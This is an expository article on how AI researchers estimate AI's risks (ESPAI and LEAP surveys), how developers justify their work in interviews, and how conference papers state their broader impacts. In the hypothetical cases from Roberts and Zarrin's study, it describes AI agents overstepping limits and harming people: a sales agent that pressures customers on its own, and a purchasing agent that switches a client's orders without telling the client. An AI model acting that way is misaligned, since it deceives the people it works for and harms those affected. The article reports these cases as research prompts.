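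An individual's choice is different again, because one person's resignation may not delay anything. Readers argued about this under Grace's 2023 post. One accused researchers of knowing that they might be "the baddies" and carrying on regardless. Another replied that most machine learning researchers don't think their own work is dangerous, and that most of them are right. The survey can't settle this disagreement, because it covers what people expect from machines that somebody will eventually build. A specialist in medical imaging could put the chance of extinction at 20% without feeling any responsibility for it.

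### Slowing down, and more research on safety

Many researchers see a real chance of disaster, but most of those AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 did not prefer slower progress. Asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate (5% "much slower" and 30% "somewhat slower"), 27% the current speed, and 39% a faster one.

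Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This ruled out a common objection to slowing down, that less careful competitors would take the lead. Slightly more people still wanted to speed up than to slow down.

The published totals don't show how many of the people who feared disaster also wanted to go faster. Someone could reasonably hold both views, because they think a few years' delay would cause deaths without making AI any safer, or because they consider a 5% risk worth taking. It's also hard to infer from someone's preference about the next five years whether they would support a halt just before machines overtake people.

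Researchers agree much more about AI safety research, which ESPAI defined as research aimed primarily at minimising the potential risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. The share who thought society should prioritise it more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

That definition is broad enough to include work on biased hiring software, so someone who thinks extinction is absurd could easily agree. Conversely, someone who expects disaster may think the situation hopeless and see no point in safety research, as Grace observed of the 2016 results. Researchers can also say that society should do more of something without giving anything up themselves.

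Respondents also read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they asked for rather than what they wanted. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents generally did not think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Many may have thought that it was too hard, or that it was too early to make progress.

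### Do the questions invite alarm?

Several researchers think that ESPAI exaggerates how worried their colleagues are. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in 2023, objected in particular to the instruction to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. He told Scientific American that not every AI researcher accepts this assumption, and that almost any answer based on it could support an alarming headline.

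He is right that the result is conditional. Someone who gives such machines a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of causing disaster if they do, thinks the overall risk from them is 2.5%. But the three direct questions about extinction didn't assume that the machines would exist, and their medians were at least 5%, so the assumption can't explain the 5% result.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such talk distracts from problems that already exist. The second complaint is a little unfair, because the questionnaire also covered misinformation, inequality and biased AI systems. According to AI Impacts, half of the respondents answered those questions before they saw any mention of extinction.

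The first complaint is stronger. One of the direct questions named a cause, the loss of human control, but the phrase "future AI advances" could cover almost any cause. One respondent who answers 5% may be thinking of an engineered virus, and another of an AI that seizes power.

It isn't clear that they were all thinking of extinction, either. AI Impacts added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to the direct questions to cover every way humanity's story might effectively end. It now acknowledges that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability, and that some respondents wrote in other disasters when they had the chance. The survey therefore supports the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction or something comparably bad, but not a 5% chance of extinction alone.

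Critics have also questioned who was surveyed and who replied. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, and suspected that busy senior people were less likely to reply. Seniority made little difference to estimates of how likely extremely bad outcomes are, but it isn't known how the ethics researchers would have answered.

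AI Impacts has a good deal of evidence that worried people were not heavily overrepresented in the survey. The invitation was vague about the subject, and 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Some groups responded less often than others, but these gaps skew the results in different directions. Women were about two thirds as likely to take part as the average invitee, and they gave less extreme forecasts in both directions. People who took their first degree in Asia also responded less often, and they gave higher chances of extinction or disempowerment.

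The most useful check is to look at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a cause. AI Impacts concludes that the headline figure can't be due to people who were already very worried about AI, and this seems right.

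But the same result supports Dietterich's doubt that most respondents perform a careful risk analysis, since someone who has only thought about the subject in a few conversations has not done one. AI Impacts' evidence that its respondents are ordinary AI researchers also makes it harder to treat their estimates as expert knowledge of extinction.

Another doubt is whether people who write "5%" mean it. Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the others' by a factor of nearly a million.

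AI Impacts replies that a researcher who thought the chance was one in a million would type 0% or 1%, and that respondents who had thought most about advanced AI gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. Both points are evidence against the typical researcher meaning one in a million, but some people may still use 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't dismiss it". In the same 2022 study, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%.

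The survey's funding is another possible source of bias. Open Philanthropy, one of its two funders, promotes effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity. AI Impacts replies that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which reduces bias. That is a fair reply to the suspicion that it rigged the results. A more plausible concern is that people who think a lot about extinction include a lot of questions about it in their surveys, and the choice of questions affects what newspapers report.

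Katja Grace defends the survey on fairly modest grounds. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and she argues that the survey shows this is false. She is right, but the exact percentages deserve much less trust, and AI Impacts itself calls them rough estimates.

### Why so few name extinction as their main worry

The contrast between the ESPAI results and the 3.4% of UCL answers that named existential risk as the main worry does not prove that either survey is badly biased, because ranking a worry is a different task from estimating a probability. ESPAI included both tasks, so the difference can be seen within one sample. AI Impacts asked 1,345 of its 2023 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, such as deepfakes. A catastrophe caused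 by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh, below deepfakes, inequality and authoritarian rulers. Yet researchers in the same survey gave disaster a median chance of 5%.

People would probably put extinction first mainly if they think it quite likely. In 2022, 9% of ESPAI respondents put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 50% or more. About a tenth of the UCL answers concerned existential risk or a closely related fear. The two figures are easy to reconcile, though they describe different groups of people and their similarity could be chance.

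Researchers can also take a risk seriously while thinking that other people worry about it for bad reasons. In 2023, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research.

### What another expert panel expected in 2026

The most recent estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. Its 339 experts answer a new set of questions every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Unlike ESPAI, LEAP follows the same people over time, but they were hand-picked, and many don't build AI. Only 76 were computer scientists when the panel began. The others included economists, people in industry and policy specialists.

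The Forecasting Research Institute reported that 57.5% of the experts it surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, almost the same as the 56% Pew found among its experts in 2024. However, 68.4% of the institute's experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

The next wave, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophe, which the institute defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Experts gave one estimate without any assumption about AI progress. They gave others for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median estimates for a catastrophe caused by AI come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026)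 and, for the middle column, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026):

| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | No assumption | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The 5% by 2100 describes a milder event than the ESPAI median does, though the figure looks similar. A disaster that killed everyone within five years would also kill more than 10% of people, so an expert's estimate for sudden extinction can't be higher than their estimate for catastrophe, and is probably much lower. But the institute's definition leaves out a future in which AI permanently takes power from humans without killing many of them, which ESPAI's direct questions include.

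ESPAI's five-outcome question is closer to LEAP's rapid scenario, because both assume machines that can do what the best humans do. Under that scenario, the median for LEAP's panel was 10% by 2100, twice its general estimate. The two questions still differ in timing, since ESPAI respondents could imagine such machines arriving in 2090, with decades to prepare, while LEAP's experts had to imagine them by 2030.

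The institute's summary of these forecasts pools all the experts, so it doesn't show what the computer scientists thought. They made up little more than a fifth of the panel, so they could have been much more or less worried than the rest without moving the median far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy in the first three waves, but those waves dealt with AI's progress, its use in science and its adoption. The groups could still disagree about whether AI will kill people.

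A second panel seems far more alarmed. The 272 risk specialists in the Delphi survey, reported in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. LEAP's experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. Much of the difference comes from the Delphi survey's lower bar for "catastrophic". When LEAP also set a lower bar and asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median expert put the chance by 2050 at 62%.

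There is some reason to give the rapid-progress column more weight than the experts did. In the spring wave, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR, an organisation that measures this, reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was close to the predicted level, with more than seven months of the year left. The result suggests that the panel underestimated the pace of progress, though it is still a long way from AI that matches the best humans at everything.

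In June and July 2026, the panel forecast AI's benefits and expected these, too, to be greater if progress is rapid. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. The median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress.

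A rough calculation shows how close such a trade-off can be. Moving from slow to rapid progress raises the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 from 1% to 5%. A catastrophe would kill at least 10% of people, or about 800 million today, so the extra four percentage points amount to at least 32 million expected deaths. Saving 1.15 million people a year from the three diseases would take about 28 years to offset that. The calculation treats medians as averages, ignores AI's other benefits, and assumes a catastrophe would kill only the minimum number. Including cures for cancer would favour rapid progress, but including a chance of full extinction would favour slow progress. Two experts who agree on every forecast in the table could therefore still prefer different scenarios.

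## Interviews with developers about the morality of their work

Interviews can show how people who foresee harm from AI reconcile that with their daily work. In the main interview studies, nearly all the developers wanted their work to do good, and most could describe ways it might hurt people. They disagreed mainly about whether preventing that harm was part of their job.

The interviews mostly reflect wealthy countries. *A Qualitative Study on Cultural Hegemony and the Impacts of AI* (Brown, Larasati and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 27 qualitative studies of how people who work on AI see its effects. Nearly all of them drew on North America, Europe and other rich places, and a further search for work on underrepresented regions found only four more.

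### From a surprise to a picture of the future

The most detailed account is *Bright and Dark Imagining*, by Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues. In 2018 and 2019 they interviewed 64 people who were creating AI tools and five executives, for about an hour each. The creators' projects included drug discovery, self-driving cars, fraud detection and video games. None of their organisations had established practices for dealing with the consequences of AI, so the developers had to work out what to do on their own.

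The interview guide included questions about what effects people's creations would have if they became a great success, and whether such thoughts changed how they worked. These questions address whether someone's own work is good for the world more directly than most surveys do. But people weren't asked to weigh the good against the harm, so we can't infer from their answers whether they thought the net effect would be good.

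According to Hagtvedt and colleagues, developers tend to start thinking about distant consequences when something surprises them, and what they imagine depends on where the surprise came from.

Most surprises come from the technology itself. Barry trained a neural network to predict whether a drug would bind to its target, and expected a yes or a no. He was thrilled when the network's probabilities also sorted the drugs into groups, which he hadn't asked for. Eric's chess program was simple, but he still wondered why it had made a particular move.

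People who regularly have this experience can come to see AI as a kind of magic, too complicated to understand fully but very promising. Hagtvedt and colleagues call the view of the future that results "bright imagining". Thomas, who worked on evolutionary algorithms, predicted a personal assistant for everyone, medicine fitted to each patient's genes, and AI teachers that adapt to each pupil, "assuming we can handle the policy issues", which he discussed much less.

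People who think this way don't deny that AI could do harm. They place the harm far in the future or blame it on bad users, and they look to legislators, ethicists or managers to prevent it. They also adopt general rules that don't affect how they design a product. Jeremy, who worked on self-driving cars, didn't want to make military AI. Zack avoided advertising. Colton wanted a big red button to switch a system off if it went wrong. Within these limits, they felt free to build whatever worked best. Jack, who modelled how proteins fit together, kept moral questions at the back of his mind, and said he might not be in the field at all if he let them influence him.

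Surprises from outside the technical work are rarer, and they tend to lead to "dark imagining", in which developers picture the harm their work could do. Josh was building a healthcare robot and cared mostly about accuracy until he saw fear in the eyes of the people testing it. Christopher discovered that his image classifier was miscounting pedestrians and bikes, and began to worry about a child on a scooter or someone in a wheelchair. Ellen, a robotics professor, used to think human-level AI would be cool, but a discussion of ethics in a zoology professor's course made her consider the implications.

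Developers who have had such a shock often try to find out how their system works. Harry, who worked on machine translation, had found it almost magical. Then he became concerned about fake stories written with a competitor's model. As he studied and improved his own algorithms, he came to see them as an ordinary machine. If a system is a machine that people can control, its builders can also prevent some of its harms. So developers start to feel personally responsible and treat the harm as a design problem.

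Alan built an AI that designs video games. A conversation with a Marxist sociologist had made him think about how such tools affect people's jobs, and he didn't want his to replace anyone, so he made it depend on human artists. It can't produce 300 games in a day, because it may have to wait a week for an artist to reply to an email. Alan called this "engineering slowness into the system". Samantha, who was building a spoken nutrition adviser for a medical study, had seen how harsh reviews of food diaries affected people who struggled with food. She studied good nutritional practice and worked with experts to put their knowledge into the tool.

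Colton's red button and Alan's waiting artist are both precautions. Colton can build his system as he would have anyway and add the button at the end, whereas Alan deliberately made a product that is worse by the usual standards of software. Hagtvedt and colleagues argue that such limits can also make people more inventive. Ray, who worked on healthcare AI, refused to accept biased data as an excuse for a biased system, which forced his team to come up with new ways to remove the bias.

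Developers who engage in dark imagining aren't necessarily pessimistic about AI. Samantha could think through everything that might go wrong with her nutrition adviser, fix most of it, and conclude that it does more good than harm. Dark imagining also didn't usually involve extinction, since developers who came across apocalyptic predictions tended to dismiss them as unrealistic.

### How common the two patterns are

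Hagtvedt and colleagues found that about half of the creators mainly engaged in bright imagining and about 30% in dark imagining, with the rest mixed. These shares don't measure how common either outlook is among practitioners, because the team recruited through AI organisations, recent papers and referrals, and deliberately asked for referrals to people with different perspectives. The interviews also took place about three years or more before ChatGPT came out.

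Few people fit only one pattern. Ryan, a founding member of a navigation AI lab, is one of the article's main examples of someone who leaves morality to others. He said safeguards were "just not my job". But the team's table of codes also lists him as imagining harms and treating moral issues as part of his work.

That table records which steps of the process appeared in each of the 64 interviews. Adding up the entries gives the following totals:

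| | Creators | Imagined harms | Treated moral issues as part of their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recounted a surprise from outside the technical work | 45 | 42 | 31 |
| Recounted no such surprise | 19 | 13 | 8 |

People who described a surprise of this sort were more likely to imagine harms (93% against 68%), as the theory predicts. But 13 people imagined harms without mentioning such a surprise, so either there are other ways to start worrying or they forgot to bring it up. The cause could also run the other way, because developers who already worry about users are more likely to go and meet them. And since the researchers derived their categories from these interviews, the same interviews can't serve as an independent test.

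The table offers less support for the idea that technical surprises lead to bright imagining, which means picturing AI doing a lot of good. Bright imagining appears in 61 of the 64 interviews, including 18 of the 20 in which the developer recounted no technical surprise. (The article's text says only one person showed no bright imagining, but the table has three.)

Imagining harm also didn't always lead people to do anything about it. Of the 55 creators who imagined harms, 18 gave no sign of treating moral issues as part of their own work.

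People who mainly imagined harms were more likely to work at universities (70%, compared with 48% of the mainly bright group). The groups are small, and Hagtvedt and colleagues are cautious about such comparisons. But it would make sense if university researchers found it easier to slow a product down than people whose employers have to sell it.

Hagtvedt and colleagues also say they can't tell which approach reduces harm more. Developers who build in limits may not do better, since Alan's slow game designer, for example, protects artists only if studios don't choose a faster one. A law could bind every studio, and the strongest calls for regulation came from people who emphasised AI's benefits. But Hagtvedt and colleagues ask where good ideas for controlling AI would come from if the people who build it didn't help find them.

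### When developers don't know what is right

A developer can see a possible harm, accept responsibility for it, and still not know what to do. Vaast (2025), in *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, calls this moral ambivalence and attributes it to reasonable arguments for opposing courses of action. It differs from the ambivalence in Bao's survey, which meant rating both the risks and the benefits of AI as high. Someone who is sure that AI does more good than harm may still be torn about whether to release a particular model.

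Vaast's study draws on two rounds of interviews with AI developers, 55 in 2020 and 43 in 2023. In 2024, the University of Sydney Business School published a seminar summary of what appears to be the same research. The summary distinguishes limited, moderate and existential ambivalence. Some developers responded by educating users or other developers, and others voiced concerns or quit their jobs. The summary groups the ways of coping into moral "distancing", "professionalizing" and "personalizing". Going by the names, developers either distance themselves from the problem or treat it as a matter of professional standards or personal conscience.

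ChatGPT came out between the two rounds of interviews, so it would be useful to know whether the answers changed. Vaast's abstract describes the rounds together and doesn't report any difference between them. The seminar summary mentions that a developer's experience of ambivalence can change over time, but that could happen during one person's career without any wider change in the field. Unless the same developers took part in both rounds, even a large difference might only reflect who agreed to talk.

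Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects* is about Tricia Griffin's doctoral thesis. Between February and October 2022, Griffin interviewed 40 developers from around the world about their dilemmas. Twenty-seven said that at some point in the previous five years, they had been unsure what the ethical thing to do was while working with a dataset or a model.

One developer had followed guidance not to collect data on people's race unless a product needed it. Newer guidance then asked companies to make sure their products worked equally well for every race. The developer could check this only by guessing people's race from other data, which raises its own ethical problems.

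Griffin also asked where developers had gone, or would go, for help with such problems. Fifteen named colleagues, 11 named their managers, and nine said there was nowhere to go. Nobody mentioned a code of ethics, though almost a hundred exist for AI.

### Whom developers hold responsible

The most direct evidence on how AI practitioners divide moral responsibility comes from *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (Orr and Davis, 2020). Orr and Davis interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from universities, government and companies. All 21 considered ethics a critical part of their work, but as a group they spread responsibility for it widely.

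Developers assigned some of the responsibility to people who make decisions before developers write any code. Several practitioners put legality first because the law gives clearer answers than ethics. Others relied on their employers. One called their company highly ethical and said its motto drove the whole operation, but couldn't remember what the letters in the motto stood for. Clients and senior managers decide what a system is for. After release, users decide what to do with it, and the system itself may behave in ways nobody foresaw.

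Practitioners accepted some of the responsibility themselves because their clients tell them what to build but not how. One said that accountability never came up in discussions with clients, who didn't understand how the algorithms worked. Another described settling for a quick improvement because only an afternoon was available. Shared responsibility may also explain why two thirds of the researchers in the UCL survey held AI's creators responsible while many of them worried mainly about its users.

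A division of moral labour can work well. Nobody expects the engineer who designs a car's brakes to set the speed limit too. But it works only if each party knows what the others have left to them. Suppose a bank orders a system that blocks suspicious payments, and the developer has to decide how suspicious a payment must look. A low threshold stops more fraud but also freezes more innocent people's money. The developer thinks of the threshold as a technical setting, the bank doesn't realise that anyone chose it, and the law doesn't mention it. Everyone has behaved fairly reasonably, yet nobody has considered how many innocent customers the bank should be willing to lock out. (Marie, one of the creators in the study by Hagtvedt and colleagues, noticed this trade-off in her own fraud detector.)

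Griffin's interviews suggest that developers often make moral decisions without recognising them as moral. One developer described balancing a measure of fairness against a measure of safety, much as they might adjust any other part of a model. Seventeen of the 40 developers said they could pause a project or withdraw part of a system to investigate a possible harm. Another 13 said they could take the matter to a manager, and seven said they lacked the authority.

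A later article by Griffin and colleagues, *Excuses, excuses* (2025), argues that it is morally unjustifiable to treat developers as central to the business of AI but marginal to its ethics. It discusses excuses that arise from the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for a harm that many people contributed to. It also puts some of the blame on developers' surroundings. The article says that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their narrow role, but that they lack a strong professional community to scrutinise their choices and their workplaces often make it hard to act on their values.

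Without such a community, whether anyone asks who might get hurt may depend partly on who is on the team. Brown and colleagues point to three studies in which practitioners treated AI's social impact as a matter of personal or professional preference. Even people who agree to be "accountable" may disagree about what that involves. *Algorithmic Accountability as a Virtue or a Mechanism?* (2025), based on interviews with 17 developers, found that those who judge actions by their consequences typically understood accountability as a form of quality control.

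### How builders of AI agents justify their choices

AI agents pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, which makes it harder to pass responsibility to the user. *From Values to Frameworks* (Roberts and Zarrin, 2025) reports interviews with 11 people who develop, market or sell these agents. Each interviewee worked through three made-up cases, divided into ten parts that mostly became more troubling.

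In the first case, a company tells a sales agent to sell as much as possible, and the agent pressures customers with aggressive but legal tactics. In the second, an agent that assigns jobs to field workers turns out to favour men, younger people and people without children. In the third, a purchasing agent switches a client's orders to suppliers with lower emissions, and the client, who doesn't know about the switch, complains about delays and higher costs.

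Roberts and Zarrin expected people to appeal to values such as fairness and privacy, but most rarely did. Many talked about the law, company policy or business practice instead. Some argued that customers should decide how to use a legal product. One software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" Others looked for technical safeguards, such as having a human make the final decision. A smaller part of the reasoning was openly moral. "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong," said a product manager, who argued on ethical grounds in eight of the ten parts.

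Most people stuck to one style of argument, though sorting the answers took a lot of judgement. Roberts and Zarrin quote an engineering manager as an example of someone who thinks in terms of safeguards, but later describe the same person as consistently focused on customers. The wording probably mattered too, because several questions were about what the person's company should do, which invites an answer about business. The cases were hypothetical, so the interviews can't show what these people would do if a real customer's money were at stake.

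### When the justifications hold

Developers in these studies gave four main reasons, each sometimes valid, for not worrying more about the harm their work might do.

A common argument is that the technology is neutral. Nick, who was automating office processes, pointed out that people can print guns with a 3D printer. One of the practitioners Orr and Davis interviewed compared AI companies with gun makers, who supply the weapon but don't decide whom to shoot, and several of Griffin's interviewees called algorithms just a tool. The argument works for things so general that their makers can't foresee or influence how anyone will use them. A mathematician who finds a faster way to multiply matrices will speed up both cancer research and surveillance, and can't help one without the other.

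The argument fails when a different design would have prevented the harm without spoiling the good uses. Christopher's classifier could overlook someone in a wheelchair even if its users behaved well. Agents weaken the argument further because, unlike OneNote, an agent might plan the robbery itself. In the sales case, the company asked only for more sales, and the agent found the pressure tactics on its own.

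Other developers think their own part is too small to matter, or that someone else makes the important decisions. Ryan saw his job as basic research. One practitioner Orr and Davis interviewed would advise clients and refuse to break the law, but said the rest was up to the client. This is a good defence for people who couldn't have known about a harm or done anything to prevent it. Someone who once fixed a bug in a popular software library isn't to blame for every program that uses it.

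But a small share of a large harm can still be large. Suppose 200 developers build a system that wrongly cuts off 10,000 people's welfare payments. That is 50 people per developer, and hardly anyone would call a decision that cut off 50 people's income trivial. (Equal shares are a simplification, since the developer who set the eligibility threshold deserves more of the blame than the one who chose the fonts.)

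Developers who say "my part is small" sometimes mean that somebody else would do the same work if they refused. That may be true, but developers who dismiss the harm for this reason can't also take credit for the patients their system helps. It does matter who does the work if the replacement would be less careful, as people at frontier labs often claim theirs would be.

Many developers answer more directly that their application is beneficial. Doug, a professor who applied AI to agriculture, looked for projects that he thought would benefit society. Jenny, who worked on transport, wasn't worried about job losses, because she expected automation to create so much wealth that people wouldn't have to work. This is the only one of the four justifications that amounts to a claim that the work is good for the world. The other three mostly explain why a harm is someone else's responsibility or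 can be dealt with later.

The claim is most convincing when a developer can say who will gain, who will lose, and how much. Joe was building a digital tracker for trucks. It helped transport companies, but he realised that the drivers would be happier without a system that let their boss monitor them. The total benefit may well be larger than the harm, but the drivers bear the harm and get little of the benefit. Jenny's argument similarly depends on the new wealth reaching people who have lost their jobs, and automation alone won't ensure that.

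The method behind a good application can also have harmful uses. If Ines published the method behind her speech software, for example, she would have to count any phone surveillance it made easier when judging her work.

Developers also expect safeguards to be in place before serious harm occurs. Doug liked to compare worrying about the distant dangers of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Matthew, who worked on healthcare, thought that AI would displace only a tiny percentage of workers each year. Eve, who built recommendation systems, wanted laws on how people use AI rather than a halt to its development. Waiting makes sense if the harm grows slowly, people can undo it, and somebody is working on the safeguards. Often nobody knows what protection a technology needs until people have used it for a while.

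Developers can misjudge how soon AI's effects will arrive. In 2018 or 2019, James, who worked on face recognition, called the potential harms of AI "sci-fi" and very far away, and looked forward to conversational AI that would assist people. ChatGPT came out within five years, and harms could arrive just as quickly.

Safeguards that developers add at the end also work only if somebody notices the problem in time. The scheduling agent in Roberts and Zarrin's second case disadvantages parents and older workers a few jobs at a time, and any one day's schedule might look normal. In the scenario, employers use the resulting figures to decide on bonuses and promotions. Some of those workers could lose their jobs before anyone thought of pressing a red button like Colton's.

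## What researchers write about the effects of their own papers

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most prestigious in AI, required each accepted paper to include a broader impact statement, a passage in which the authors assess the work's effects on society. These statements, written by thousands of people, are the nearest thing to a large record of how researchers judge their own work. Interviews reach only a few dozen developers at a time, and survey questions are mostly about AI as a whole.

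### Before the requirement

Researchers rarely discussed their work's effects on society without being asked. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) analysed 100 highly cited papers presented at NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Sixty-eight mentioned no societal need the work might serve, 17 named one without explaining how the work would help, 11 gave some explanation, and four made a rigorous case. Only two papers mentioned that the work could do harm, and only one of those discussed the harm. The 98 that did not mention harm included papers on identifying people in images and on swapping faces.

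These papers were influential rather than typical. Conference papers are also short, and, as Birhane and colleagues point out, authors write them to persuade reviewers from their own community. A researcher who took up speech recognition to help deaf people might well leave that out to make room for another accuracy figure. We can learn from these papers what authors thought reviewers wanted, but not much about whether they thought their work was good for the world.

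### What the 2020 rule asked for

NeurIPS told authors in its call for papers to include a statement on the ethical aspects and future consequences of their work, and to "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes". It didn't ask which would be larger, so an author could comply without judging the net effect. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and people with theoretical papers could simply write that they foresaw no consequences for society.

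It was unclear whether a candid impact statement could get a paper rejected. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) note in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that the organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also listed ethical considerations as a possible reason for rejection. An author who had thought of an alarming misuse therefore had some reason not to mention it.

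Most authors complied with a short statement. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found that they averaged 169 words. The shortest were just "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and covered misuse, fairness and energy use.

About 10% of papers effectively opted out of including a statement about their effects. The share was 25% among theory papers and 2% among applications papers. Three quarters of the theory papers still included some kind of statement, although it was optional.

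In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey of about 50 researchers, cited by Ashurst and colleagues, the vast majority had spent less than two hours writing their statements, and just under half had spent less than one.

### Benefits, caveats and denials

Nanayakkara and colleagues read the papers' statements in random order, sorting passages into themes as they went. One of them did the sorting, and all three met regularly to check it. They stopped after 300 statements, when new ones added little, and then counted how often selected themes came up.

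Some authors discussed both good and bad effects. Others described the benefits at length and added a short caveat. One team working on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, noted that any such method might have military uses and added, "Our work is no exception." Others mentioned only benefits. Nanayakkara and colleagues didn't count how many authors took each approach.

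Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative" per statement. At least one synonym of "positive" appeared in 90% of statements, and at least one of "negative" in 80%. This rough measure suggests a mild tilt towards benefits, but it misses anyone who writes that a tool could help hospitals or the police without calling that good or bad.

Some authors denied any harm. One team wrote, "Our work does not have any negative societal impacts," and another wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". In 27 of the 300 statements (9%), authors indicated that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In another 30, authors called their work theoretical but described possible or indirect consequences, such as better tools for preventing leaks of private information.

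A subtler form of denial is to say that a paper adds little. One team argued that its method for fitting 3D models of human bodies to images improved on existing technology without introducing "a radical new capability", and so was unlikely to make misuse easier. That is often true of a single paper. But if 50 papers in a row each improve a technique for faking faces by 5%, the technique ends up more than eleven times as good (1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 11.5), even though each team could have made the same argument.

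Some of the harms that authors described were specific. One team built an algorithm that plans the work of community health workers, and warned that some of them could lose their jobs because of it. Another team, working on genetic risk scores, noted that the scores are more accurate for people of European ancestry and could widen gaps in health.

Bias came up in 24% of the statements, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and work in 6%. These figures count both benefits and harms, so a mention of privacy could mean that the research protects it or threatens it. Efficiency was the most common theme, at 30%, and authors sometimes treated it as good in itself without saying what society would gain.

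In 24% of the statements, authors indicated who might be responsible for dealing with the harms. They named companies, policymakers, people who deploy AI systems, and researchers, sometimes including themselves. Developers who were interviewed divided responsibility in much the same way.

### From a statement to a checklist

The separate statement was compulsory for only one year. In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers replaced it with a checklist, explaining that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The checklist asked whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Any such discussion now counted towards the paper's page limit, which was raised by one page.

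NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist. Authors don't need a section on broader impacts, but NeurIPS asks them in its handbook to consider negative effects and to be open about consequences they know of or anticipate. The checklist now asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts on society. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify their answer in a sentence or two. This justification was optional under the NeurIPS (2022) guidelines. According to the instructions reprinted in *FormCoach* (2025), the conference rejects papers that lack the checklist, but generally doesn't reject a paper for a "no".

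The question is about what the paper contains, so an author can answer "yes" and still deny harm. *ImmuVis* (2026), which presents a model for biomedical images, answers "yes" and states that the authors foresee no direct negative impacts. It also mentions a safeguard in case the model ever contributes to diagnosis, so the authors had evidently considered that it might be unreliable. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) answers "yes" and refers readers to other parts of the paper. *ARA* (2026), which concerns automated checks on whether research can be reproduced, gives a more informative answer that names both the relief for overwhelmed reviewers and the possible damage to the social contract behind peer review.

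The largest recent count comes from EMNLP, a leading NLP conference with a similar checklist. In June 2025, ACL Rolling Review announced that authors' answers would appear alongside accepted papers (*EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*). Jinnath and Zhao (*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, 2026) analysed the checklists of 3,214 papers and found that 53% of authors in the main track did not report discussing any potential risks of their work.

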